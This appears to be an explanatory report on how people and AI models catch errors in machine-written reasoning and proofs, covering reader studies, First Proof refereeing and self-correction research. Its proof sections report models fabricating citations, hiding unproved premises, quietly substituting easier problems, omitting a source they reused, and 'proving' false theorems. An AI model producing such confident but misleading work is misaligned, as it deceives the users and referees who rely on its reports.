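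People who found the wrong step didn't always understand what was wrong with it. Of the 21 who found the error in step-by-step reasoning, 10 also chose the right type of error from a list. None of the 12 who found it in plan-then-solve reasoning did. Some of the options were similar, such as an incorrect assumption and an incorrect fact, so the list itself may explain some of the wrong choices.

Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. If five solutions to the tile problem ended in 50 and one ended in 100, a participant could spot the odd one out without checking any steps. This may be why people flagged between 92% and 96% of the planted errors in every format, even the direct answers, where they caught 25 of 26. People who saw only one solution, as chatbot users usually do, would probably catch a smaller share.

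The two studies tested structure in different ways, so they disagree less than they seem to about whether it helps. Zhou and colleagues displayed the same reasoning in different formats, whereas Lim and colleagues had a model write different reasoning for each format. The step-by-step format in Lim and colleagues' study also had numbered steps, so it was closer to Zhou and colleagues' text in steps than to their plain text. Both studies' results are compatible with the idea that readers benefit from seeing the steps separately and knowing where each value comes from, but gain little from added plans and templates.

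### What a reader can't trace

Following the dependencies shows a reader which claims support each other, but those links may not show how the model produced the text. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people could work out which steps influenced others as the model produced the text.

The researchers used reasoning traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B, another downloadable model, had written for grade-school problems. To measure influence, they experimented on the text:

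1. They chose a target sentence in the trace and deleted one earlier sentence, leaving everything else before the target in place.
2. They had the model write the next sentence again. They turned off the random element in its choice of words, so that only the deletion could change the result.
3. Another language model scored how similar the new sentence was to the original. A score of 2 or less out of 10 meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a score of 8 or more meant that it hadn't. The researchers ignored scores in between.

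Eighty people with university degrees then saw the trace up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. They had to pick the only one of the four that had influenced the target. They also saw how the target would begin if that sentence were missing.

Participants averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best score was 48%. People with a scientific background did no better than others, and neither did those who took longer. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right on only 40% of those questions.

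In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," even though one of the four options restates the problem, including the 60 meters, and looks like the obvious source.

Phrases like this can evidently steer what a model writes next, and a reader has little chance of guessing that. But the deletion test doesn't measure logical support. In another problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many. The target sentence multiplies 4 by 20, which depends logically on both facts. Most participants chose a sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many. The test counted this as wrong because the trace repeated that fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention changed little. The correct choice was "Seattle has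 20 sheep." Without it, the model turned to a different part of the problem, though it might still have done the same multiplication a few sentences later.

The low score therefore doesn't mean that readers can't follow an argument. To check the number of sheep, a reader needs to know whether 4 times 20 gives the right figure for Charleston, and both facts matter for that. The result is more of a problem for readers who treat the trace as an account of how the model worked, and it fits the other evidence that they shouldn't.

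The exact figure also depends on the questions. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below chance. Levy and colleagues selected the 50 questions partly to balance the two models, so a different mix would have given a different average.

### From short problems to long answers

The researchers knew where each error was in these school problems, so they could tell whether a reader had found it. They also chose problems that participants could understand. Even so, people who were looking for errors misjudged about a quarter of the solutions in plain text. The studies also show that changing the format can affect how well people locate an error, at least in a short solution.

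Studies that plant errors can't show how often chatbot users miss them, since people may check less when most answers are right. A planted error is also a single change to an otherwise sound solution. Natural errors can come in groups. On harder problems, *ProJudge* (2025) found solutions with as many as eight wrong steps of four different types.

Readers are also more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer answer. Suppose a reader correctly accepts a sound step 98% of the time, and that mistakes on different steps are independent. The chance of getting through five sound steps without a false alarm is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. For 97 sound steps it is 0.98⁹⁷, or about 14%, so even a reader who did very well on the tile problem would probably raise at least one false alarm on a trace that long, and would need time to rule out each one.

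In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users how they diagnosed a faulty reasoning trace. Some started with the plan, some with key assumptions and results, and one looked for places where the model repeated itself. Several complained about the length of traces. Four said they couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises when the reasoning branched or corrected itself. The researchers later had people test a tool for finding errors, and one of the traces they gave them was 97 steps long.

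The tool, ReasonDiag, draws each sentence as a circle and links it to the sentences it depends on. It marks suspected errors in red, along with the later steps that rely on them. A mathematics student followed the links back from the final answer of the 97-step trace to a subtraction where the model had written that it needed to borrow from the thousands but had not reduced the thousands digit.

Another user examined DeepSeek R1's answer to a question about baseball statistics. The model introduced a figure with phrases such as "I recall" and "but I'm not sure", then used it as a fact in later steps without confirming it. It also gathered facts about another player, Roy White, but dropped him without making the comparison that the question called for. The user found the first problem by tracing how later steps relied on earlier ones and the second by looking for what was missing, and a check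 of the arithmetic would not have revealed either.

Sixteen people who tried the tool gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether these people found more errors with the tool than without it, and the preference votes in the previous study are a reason not to rely on such ratings. The red marks also need checking, because in a technical test the tool caught 80% of the errors that human annotators had found, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. At those rates, if a trace had 100 checkable steps and 10 errors, the tool would flag about 26 steps, of which 8 would be wrong.

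Two studies of AI agents measured how accurately people checked the agents' work. Agents carry out tasks such as searching the web, so users have to check actions as well as reasoning. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that picks out the evidence for an agent's answer and lets the user inspect it. Participants checked answers more efficiently with the tool and were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 75.0% without it, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, they were right 67.9% of the time with the tool and 60.7% without it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. The large improvement on school problems may therefore not carry over to longer tasks,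 although checking faster with the same accuracy is still useful.

With natural errors, it can be hard to say which step is wrong. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, who hesitated so much over hard problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three annotators out of five could agree. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on the earliest error in 66.7% of those to GSM8K problems and 47.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set. If a study scored ordinary readers on such solutions, some of its answer key would be debatable.

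The errors that models make on their own don't always change the final answer. *ProcessBench* contains solutions written by downloadable models from 2024. Among those with the correct final answer, 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems (GSM8K) and 51.8% of the solutions to Olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) contained a wrong step. A reader who only compares the final answer with an independent calculation would therefore accept few flawed solutions to the grade-school problems, but about half of the Olympiad solutions they accepted would be flawed.

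## What experts find in machine-written proofs

A proof problem usually states the result to be proved, so every attempt reaches the same conclusion and the reader can judge only the argument. When an Olympiad problem asks for a final answer instead, the reader can at least check a flawed solution's answer against an independent calculation.

One false claim can invalidate a proof even if every other step is valid. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model's attempt at a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model had shown that a certain set of numbers can't contain both d and −d. Later in the proof, it treated this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second, so the later part of the proof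 is unsupported. To notice this, a reader has to remember exactly what the earlier part established.

### Ten problems in a week

On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research as a test of AI (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). They knew the answers but kept them encrypted for a short time. Most mathematicians would call the results they asked for lemmas, which are small theorems used to prove a larger one. Anyone could submit solutions for a week, and the organizers didn't grade them.

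The organizers had also tried the questions on models. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, published that February, the models wrote confident proofs for all ten questions. Two were correct, and one of those was nearly identical to an existing proof. The magazine described most of the public submissions as "very convincing nonsense". Experts began questioning several credible-looking submissions almost as soon as the official solutions came out.

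OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the solutions had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five. The company had concluded from the organizers' commentary and outside mathematicians' analysis that its proof for Problem 2 was wrong. One of its researchers said that many of the team were familiar with the fields that Problems 4 and 6 came from, and both of those solutions remained among the five.

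The model had human help with the five solutions. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked the model to expand parts of a proof after hearing from experts, and chose the best of several attempts. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences later reported a combined total of at least six solutions across all models, and said the organizers had found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

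### Thirty referees

For the second round, the organizers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. The organizers gave each of four systems 24 hours and no human help. One system, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, received a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to work on a problem and check the results.

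Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard on June 4 and 5, 2026. They read the solutions under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, without knowing which system had written each one, and two or three of them reported on each solution. A solution with a gap needed only minor revisions if the referee was sure that a competent mathematician could fix it without a second review. If the referee would have to see the correction, the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection. A correct, comprehensible proof couldn't be rated lower than minor revisions for bad writing or missing citations alone.

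| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

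Seventeen of the 39 solutions received one of the first two verdicts, which counted as a pass. ProofCouncil submitted only nine solutions because of a technical fault, and the Princeton team reported that faults had corrupted its run. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, but no system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry.

Barkallah and colleagues turned these referee reports into a dataset for testing automated proof graders. They left out one system, Momus, whose proofs each contained many errors, and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. Of the 16 remaining proofs, 13 were flawed, with 24 distinct errors among them. The systems' overall failure rate was lower than 13 in 16. Excluding Momus, they submitted 29 solutions, of which 13 failed and 16 passed. The dataset apparently includes all the failures but only the three passing solutions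 that every referee rated essentially flawless.

### Where the proofs broke

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the second-round solutions tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones. Length is therefore a poor sign of care. A reader who spot-checks a proof will mostly pick routine steps and find them correct.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, use the problem authors' comments to sort the first-round errors into four types. The second-round referees' reports contain similar cases of at least three of these types.

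Some of the errors are fabricated citations. On a first-round question in topology, models cited lemmas that don't exist. In the second round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result it had to prove for Problem 4 from an essentially equivalent theorem, which it claimed to quote from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

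A smuggled premise is a substantial claim that the model presents as background knowledge, with no proof or citation. In one first-round question, the model had to determine whether two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events have probability zero, which these two don't. The model assumed that one of them was equivalent to a simpler, well-understood measure, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The assumption is false in three dimensions, the case in question, but the model's deductions from it were correct. ChatGPT's second-round solution to Problem 8 had a similar gap. It covered the easy material at length and then appealed to standard arguments for the crucial step, which the referees found insufficient.

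Models also replaced the problem with an easier one without saying so. One first-round problem was to find a random process that settles into a given distribution. The model gave a trivial construction of a kind the problem had ruled out, using the distribution itself to set the process's moves. On Problem 4 of the second round, UCLA's system proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. A reader could follow either argument in full without finding a false step, and would notice the substitution only by going back to the question.

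Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's last type is a gap between local steps and the global conclusion. In a question about smoothing a surface with corners, the model correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each corner. But it never checked that the separate smoothings fit together where the regions overlap, which the proof also required.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker 2025 model, had written for three of the first-round questions. None was correct. They confirmed no fabricated citations but found a smuggled premise in every proof. They also searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and had a language model judge the hits, but this caught the problem in only four. In the other four, the model had applied a real theorem or formula where it doesn't hold, without any suspicious wording. Eight proofs are too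 few to show how common each type of error is, but they show that searching for suspicious phrases isn't enough.

Some errors were much easier to catch. Momus's solution to Problem 4 began with two inequalities about the dimensions of rectangles. A referee imagined enlarging all the rectangles by a factor of c, which multiplies one side of each inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. The two sides grow at different rates, so the inequalities can't hold at every size.

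### "Everywhere" and "almost everywhere"

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 5 contained a subtler error. The problem concerns an equation for a quantity that varies along a line and over time, with random noise and an extra push wherever the quantity equals zero. The task was to prove or disprove that the system has at most one invariant distribution, which is a set of probabilities for the system's possible states that stays the same as time passes.

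ChatGPT correctly showed that an invariant distribution exists. To rule out a second one, it relied on a published result that, roughly, the system has no chance of going from a given starting state into any set of states to which the known distribution gives probability zero. ChatGPT cited this as true for every starting state. The published result covers only *almost* every starting state, which allows exceptions as long as the known distribution gives them a total probability of zero.

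A simpler system shows why the exceptions matter. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 changes once a second. If it is exactly 0, it stays there. Otherwise it jumps to a random point in the interval, with all points equally likely.

1. The uniform distribution is invariant. A number chosen uniformly has no chance of being exactly 0, so it jumps, and its new position is again uniform.
2. From every starting point except 0, the number has no chance of landing on any particular point. The uniform distribution gives the single exception probability zero, so this property holds almost everywhere.
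3. A number that starts at 0 stays at 0 forever, which gives a second invariant distribution.

So the "almost everywhere" property can hold even when there are two invariant distributions. If it also held at 0, the number couldn't stay there, and there would be no second distribution. Similarly, a second distribution for the equation in Problem 5 could lie entirely within the starting states that the published result leaves out. Ruling this out was the difficult part of the problem, and the "key point" in ChatGPT's own text was that the property holds at every point.

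All three referees rejected the solution, and the organizers remarked that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. The usual checks on a multi-step answer don't expose it, because the numbered claims support each other in the right order and the conclusion, that the system has at most one invariant distribution, is correct. To find the error, a reader has to open the cited source, notice the word "almost", and understand that the proof needs the stronger version.

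ProofCouncil, which mainly used the same underlying model, solved the problem. It proved an estimate strong enough to handle every starting state, using a different approach from the human proof. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

### An error that wasn't in the proof

Expert readers can also raise false alarms. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released proofs of ten open problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that mathematicians still had to check that the formal version of each problem matched the original. In August, *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) described a detailed reading of the arguments.

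An early stage of the audit had found what looked like a reversed condition. The proof concerned games in which players attempt many rounds at once. One step required the average chance of failure in the remaining rounds to exceed a threshold, δ, but the reviewers' version of the formula used the chance of success. If players fail 10% of the time and δ is 20%, the reversed condition is met but the correct one is not, so the difference could invalidate the proof.

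The mistake was in the reviewers' copy. A bar over an event means that the event doesn't happen, and the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula and could have supported a counterexample to it. The criticism was withdrawn from the audit after someone looked at the typeset page.

After this correction, the audit showed no confirmed substantive error in any of the main results. This does not establish that every proof is correct, because one reviewer could not consider the analytic work in another chapter fully checked.

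### Proofs of false theorems

Users sometimes ask a model to prove something false. *BrokenMath*, a 2025 benchmark by Petrov and colleagues, tests how models respond to such requests by altering theorems so that they no longer hold. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, reports that the strongest model in that test produced a "proof" of the altered statement about 29% of the time. Attempts to reduce this behavior made it less common but didn't eliminate it.

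Suppose half of a researcher's 100 conjectures are false and a model proves all the true ones. At this 29% rate, it would also produce about 15 proofs of false conjectures. Nearly a quarter of the 65 proofs would be worthless, and the researcher would have to find out which. The rate for a current model may be very different, but the calculation shows why a proof from a model that rarely rejects a conjecture is weak evidence for the theorem.

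A model can also try to prove a false claim that nobody suggested to it. Problem 1 in First Proof's second round was a neutral question about whether a certain mathematical structure exists. It does, but Momus tried to prove that it doesn't.

Koren also compared three ways of using Claude Opus 4.8 on the same problem in economic theory. A single pass with no outside check produced the most polished text, while a team of agents that had to mark every unproved claim produced the least polished, with its gaps visible as a result. This was one person's comparison on one problem, but it is a useful warning against judging a proof by how polished it looks.

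### Better provers, slow readers

The error rates from early 2026 are now out of date. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in September a harness named Ansatz, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved nine of the ten second-round problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), several independent proof-checking programs accepted it within a day, without any journal refereeing.

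Expert reviews from First Proof's third round, in October, show the change. First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten new problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on newer models, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. A harness using the downloadable model Kimi K3 solved none, and all of its submissions contained major errors. How often a proof is wrong therefore still depends heavily on which system wrote it.

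Referees in this round scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof could score lower than no answer. Siege, Anthropic's harness, gave no answer to five problems and got three of the other five right. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in research mathematics, points out that this scoring accounts for the burden of reading an incorrect proof. It also warns against pooling results from the second and third rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

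The burden of checking proofs has not fallen along with the cost of writing them. GPT-6 Astra's run on all ten problems cost $36, while grading the round again took thirty experts and a two-day meeting. If all thirty referees in the second round worked both days, they spent 60 working days on 39 solutions, about a day and a half on each. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced its solutions for less than $12 apiece.

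Some solutions take referees much longer to judge. ProofCouncil's second-round answer to Problem 8 relied on a "fact" that isn't in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true, spent a lot of time working out how someone might prove it, and still debated whether to reject the solution. A referee of another solution estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair the text. Correct proofs can also be slow to read. One referee accepted UCLA's solution to Problem 6 as technically flawless but found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

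The reviewers also need to know the relevant literature. In the second round, three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz on Möbius bands. Two of the proofs didn't cite it, even though they reused its labels for points and lines. A reader who had never seen the paper could have verified every step and still thought the argument was the model's own. The referee who complained most sharply about UCLA's omission was evidently Schwartz. Citations have since improved, but in the third round the referees judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

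In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in a single day. Within four days, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) consider normal for research mathematics. In *On mass-produced math*, they counted complete computer-checkable certificates for 42% of the results. At the second round's pace of a day and a half per solution, specialists in the relevant fields would need more than 300 working days to read the remaining results, about 216 in all.

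## Whether models can find and fix their own errors

Having a model check its own work costs far less than paying a specialist for a day and a half. Users can ask the model to recheck its answer, and developers can build this step into a product so that users see only the revised answer. This helps only if the revised answer is more likely to be right than the first one.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model revising its own answer with no new information, tools or outside feedback. They also ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct one to begin with. One possible explanation is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it, as with a path drawn through a maze. Another is that a second attempt gives the model more text to work in, and therefore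 more computation.

### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Suppose a model says that 200 tiles cover 100 square feet because it got the area of each tile wrong, and the correct total is 50. The user then asks it to review its work. To correct itself as a careful person would, the model has to detect that there is an error, locate the step that contains it, and fix that step. It could fail at any of these, for instance by misidentifying the tile count as the error. It could also reach 50 by solving the problem again, without identifying the error.

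Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can find errors and whether they can fix them. They had Google's PaLM 2 write step-by-step solutions to five kinds of simple task, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first error in each solution. In one solution, the model drops the word "hypochlorite" when merging two partial lists. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such errors were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, only 53% of the time.

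The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the error. Their program removed the faulty step and everything after it, had the model write a different step, and let it continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the program picked a step at random. Finding the error was evidently a large part of the difficulty. But the model also never had to decide whether to change anything, and a model working alone can make its answer worse by deciding wrongly.

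*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble finding the first wrong step in a student's solution even when they could see a correct one, so being unable to solve the problem doesn't fully explain the difficulty. When Tyen and colleagues asked models to judge every step separately, the models more often reported errors in solutions that had none. People who check a 97-step trace one step at a time face the same problem of false alarms.

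### Checking before the answer and after it

Models that write a reasoning trace often reconsider their work within it, before the user sees any answer. *ReflCtrl* (2025) identifies these passages by phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check". A model can also make a second pass later, when it receives its finished answer with an instruction to review it.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines what the checking inside a trace achieves. The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each of eight downloadable reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of math problems. They used another model to mark every place where a trace reached a possible final answer. They treated everything after the first such answer as reflection, and compared each answer with the one before it.

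More than 90% of the reflections ended in the same answer as before, whether that answer was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

A reader who sees "let me double-check" in a trace therefore has little reason to assume that the check could have changed the answer. The study may still understate how much models correct themselves, because its definition excludes slips that a model catches halfway through its first attempt.

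Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on traces they had cut off after anywhere from one to six answers. Models trained on the traces with the most reflection scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least. Nearly all the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from correcting them afterwards.

### When a second pass pays

Whether a second pass raises accuracy depends on three numbers. Let p again be the share of first answers that are right. Let r now stand for the repair rate, the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right, and b for the breakage rate, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Then

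new accuracy = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r.

Revision helps if it repairs more answers than it breaks, so (1 − p)r has to exceed pb. Rearranged, the condition is

r / b > p / (1 − p).

If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and revision breaks 3% of those answers, it loses 27. To improve the model's accuracy, revision must repair more than 27 of the 100 wrong answers, so the repair rate r must be above 27%. If the model starts with 600 correct answers, the same breakage rate breaks 18 of them. Revision then has to repair more than 18 of the 400 wrong answers, so r only has to exceed 4.5%.

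The same condition gives a break-even accuracy, r / (r + b). Revision helps a model whose first-pass accuracy is below that level and hurts one above it. In one of Tyen and colleagues' tasks, tracking objects as people swap them, the model repaired 43.9% of wrong answers (r) and broke 6.7% of right ones (b), so the break-even accuracy is about 87%. They calculate that at those rates a model starting at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%, even though it was given the locations of its errors. The breakage rate is uncertain because there were only 45 right answers, of which the model broke 3.

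Comparisons like this hold r and b fixed while p changes. In practice, a better model will probably have different values of r and b, because the errors it still makes may be the hardest to notice.

### The early experiments

Huang and colleagues had four models answer questions, criticize their own answers, and answer again, for up to two rounds. The questions included some from CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice set about everyday knowledge.

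| Model | Task | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
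| Llama 2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Accuracy fell in every row. The smaller drops for the two GPT-4 models come from samples of 200 questions, so some of them could be due to chance, but the losses for Llama 2 and for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA are far too large for chance to explain. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They add that wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look somewhat relevant, so telling a model to look for problems may lead it to choose one of them.

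Training might improve a model's ability to revise its answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate examples of successful corrections. The resulting models mostly made small edits or none. Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded the second answer had a similar result, because a model can earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

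The SCoRe method trains a model in two stages. The first stage rewards good second answers while keeping the model's first answers close to what they were, so that there are still mistakes to practice on. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the change in correctness between them, so the model gets extra reward for correcting a wrong answer and a heavy penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

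On MATH, a set of competition problems, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers, while the SCoRe model's rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. The SCoRe model corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers, compared with about 10% for the untrained model, and changed only 2.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 30%. SCoRe therefore mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. The training also affects which answer a user should keep. When exactly one of the two answers was right, it was the first in 77% of cases for the untrained model and the second in 81% for the SCoRe model.

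The benefit of the second pass itself is modest. A version of the model trained to answer only once scored 61.8%, 2.6 points below SCoRe's 64.4%, which requires writing two answers.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies report gains as well as losses. The clearest gains come from a task where a model can easily check an answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logical formulas such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)" and asked them to set each letter to true or false so that the whole formula was true. A solution can take a long search to find, but a model can check it by going through the brackets. With a second pass, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. No model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from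 right to wrong.

Gains were much smaller on multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, even though the models there also wrote a critique of each answer before revising it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved most, from 42.0% to 47.75%. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all its answers but changed another 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Gains were larger on tasks whose answers two other models had rated easy to verify. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a second independent attempt, so some of the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than from checking.

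In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They built a benchmark called CorrectBench and used it to test a range of correction methods on 11 models. In one intrinsic method, Chain-of-Verification, a model writes questions to check its draft, answers them, and then revises. This raised average accuracy across the models from 86.5% to 92.2% on GSM8K, from 75.1% to 79.3% on MATH, and from 18.6% to 37.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But another intrinsic method, Reflexion without its usual tools, lowered GSM8K accuracy by 19 points.

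They also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification corrected wrong answers and how often it changed right answers to wrong ones, and describe the results as high correction and low misjudgment. The results look less favorable when those rates are combined with the model's first-pass accuracy, which they report separately.

| Task | First-pass accuracy | Repair rate | Breakage rate | Implied change |
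|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 points |
| AQUA (math) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 points |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 points |

On HotpotQA, the model corrected more than half of its errors, but its accuracy barely improved because it had few errors to correct. The rates and the accuracies may come from slightly different samples, so the small changes could be small losses.

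#### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested three older models on 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K and found that better models repaired a smaller share of their errors. If this pattern holds more widely, revision is even harder to justify for better models.

| Model | First-pass accuracy | Wrong solutions | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
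| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |

Li's "error depth" hypothesis is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. If a model divides 60 by 12 and gets 6, it will probably correct the mistake when it redoes the division, but a model that has taken "a six-inch square" to mean six square inches may well misread it again. Consistent with the hypothesis, calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's.

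The hypothesis is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek repaired 5 of its 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate (6% to 35%) includes the other two models' rates. The study also had the models classify their own errors, even though it was testing their ability to understand those errors.

Claude 3 Haiku labeled only 10% of its wrong solutions incorrect, yet fixed 29% of them when asked to verify and correct them. It was presumably solving some problems again from scratch without identifying the error. GPT-3.5's high detection rate is hard to interpret because Li showed the models only wrong solutions, so a model that labeled everything incorrect would have scored 100%.

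For the same reason, the study has no breakage rates, but the formula gives the highest rate each model could have before revision lowered its accuracy. DeepSeek's five repairs would cancel out if revision broke 5 of its 470 right answers, or about 1%. For GPT-3.5, the limit is 45 of 332, or nearly 14%.

Li also had the models say where each error was before correcting it. GPT-3.5 and Claude then repaired about half as many errors as they had without this step. This is compatible with the results of Tyen and colleagues, who gave models the correct locations, because a model's own guess is often wrong. Li writes that locating the errors first hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8.

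#### Repeated revision

A user who doubts a model's revised answer may ask it to revise again. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues had six models, up to Gemini 2.0 Flash, review their answers as many as five times. The models answered the same questions both in their own words and by choosing from a list. One set of questions asked what a pronoun referred to, and the other was about common misconceptions.

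When models answered in their own words, they fixed many errors in the first round or two of revision, then increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. When they chose from a list, they rarely changed their answers, which preserved the right ones but left most errors uncorrected. In both formats, accuracy mostly leveled off after one or two rounds. But revision cut GPT-3.5's accuracy by about half on CommonSenseQA, which is also multiple choice, so multiple-choice answers aren't always stable.

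Accuracy should level off somewhat over repeated rounds. If the repair rate r and the breakage rate b stayed the same in every round, accuracy would move towards the break-even level, r / (r + b). With a repair rate of 30% and a breakage rate of 10%, that level is 75%. A model starting at 60% would rise to 66%, then about 70%, then 72%, while one starting at 90% would drop to 84% and then 80%. Real rates change, because an error that has survived one review is probably harder to catch in the next.

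#### Choosing which revisions to accept

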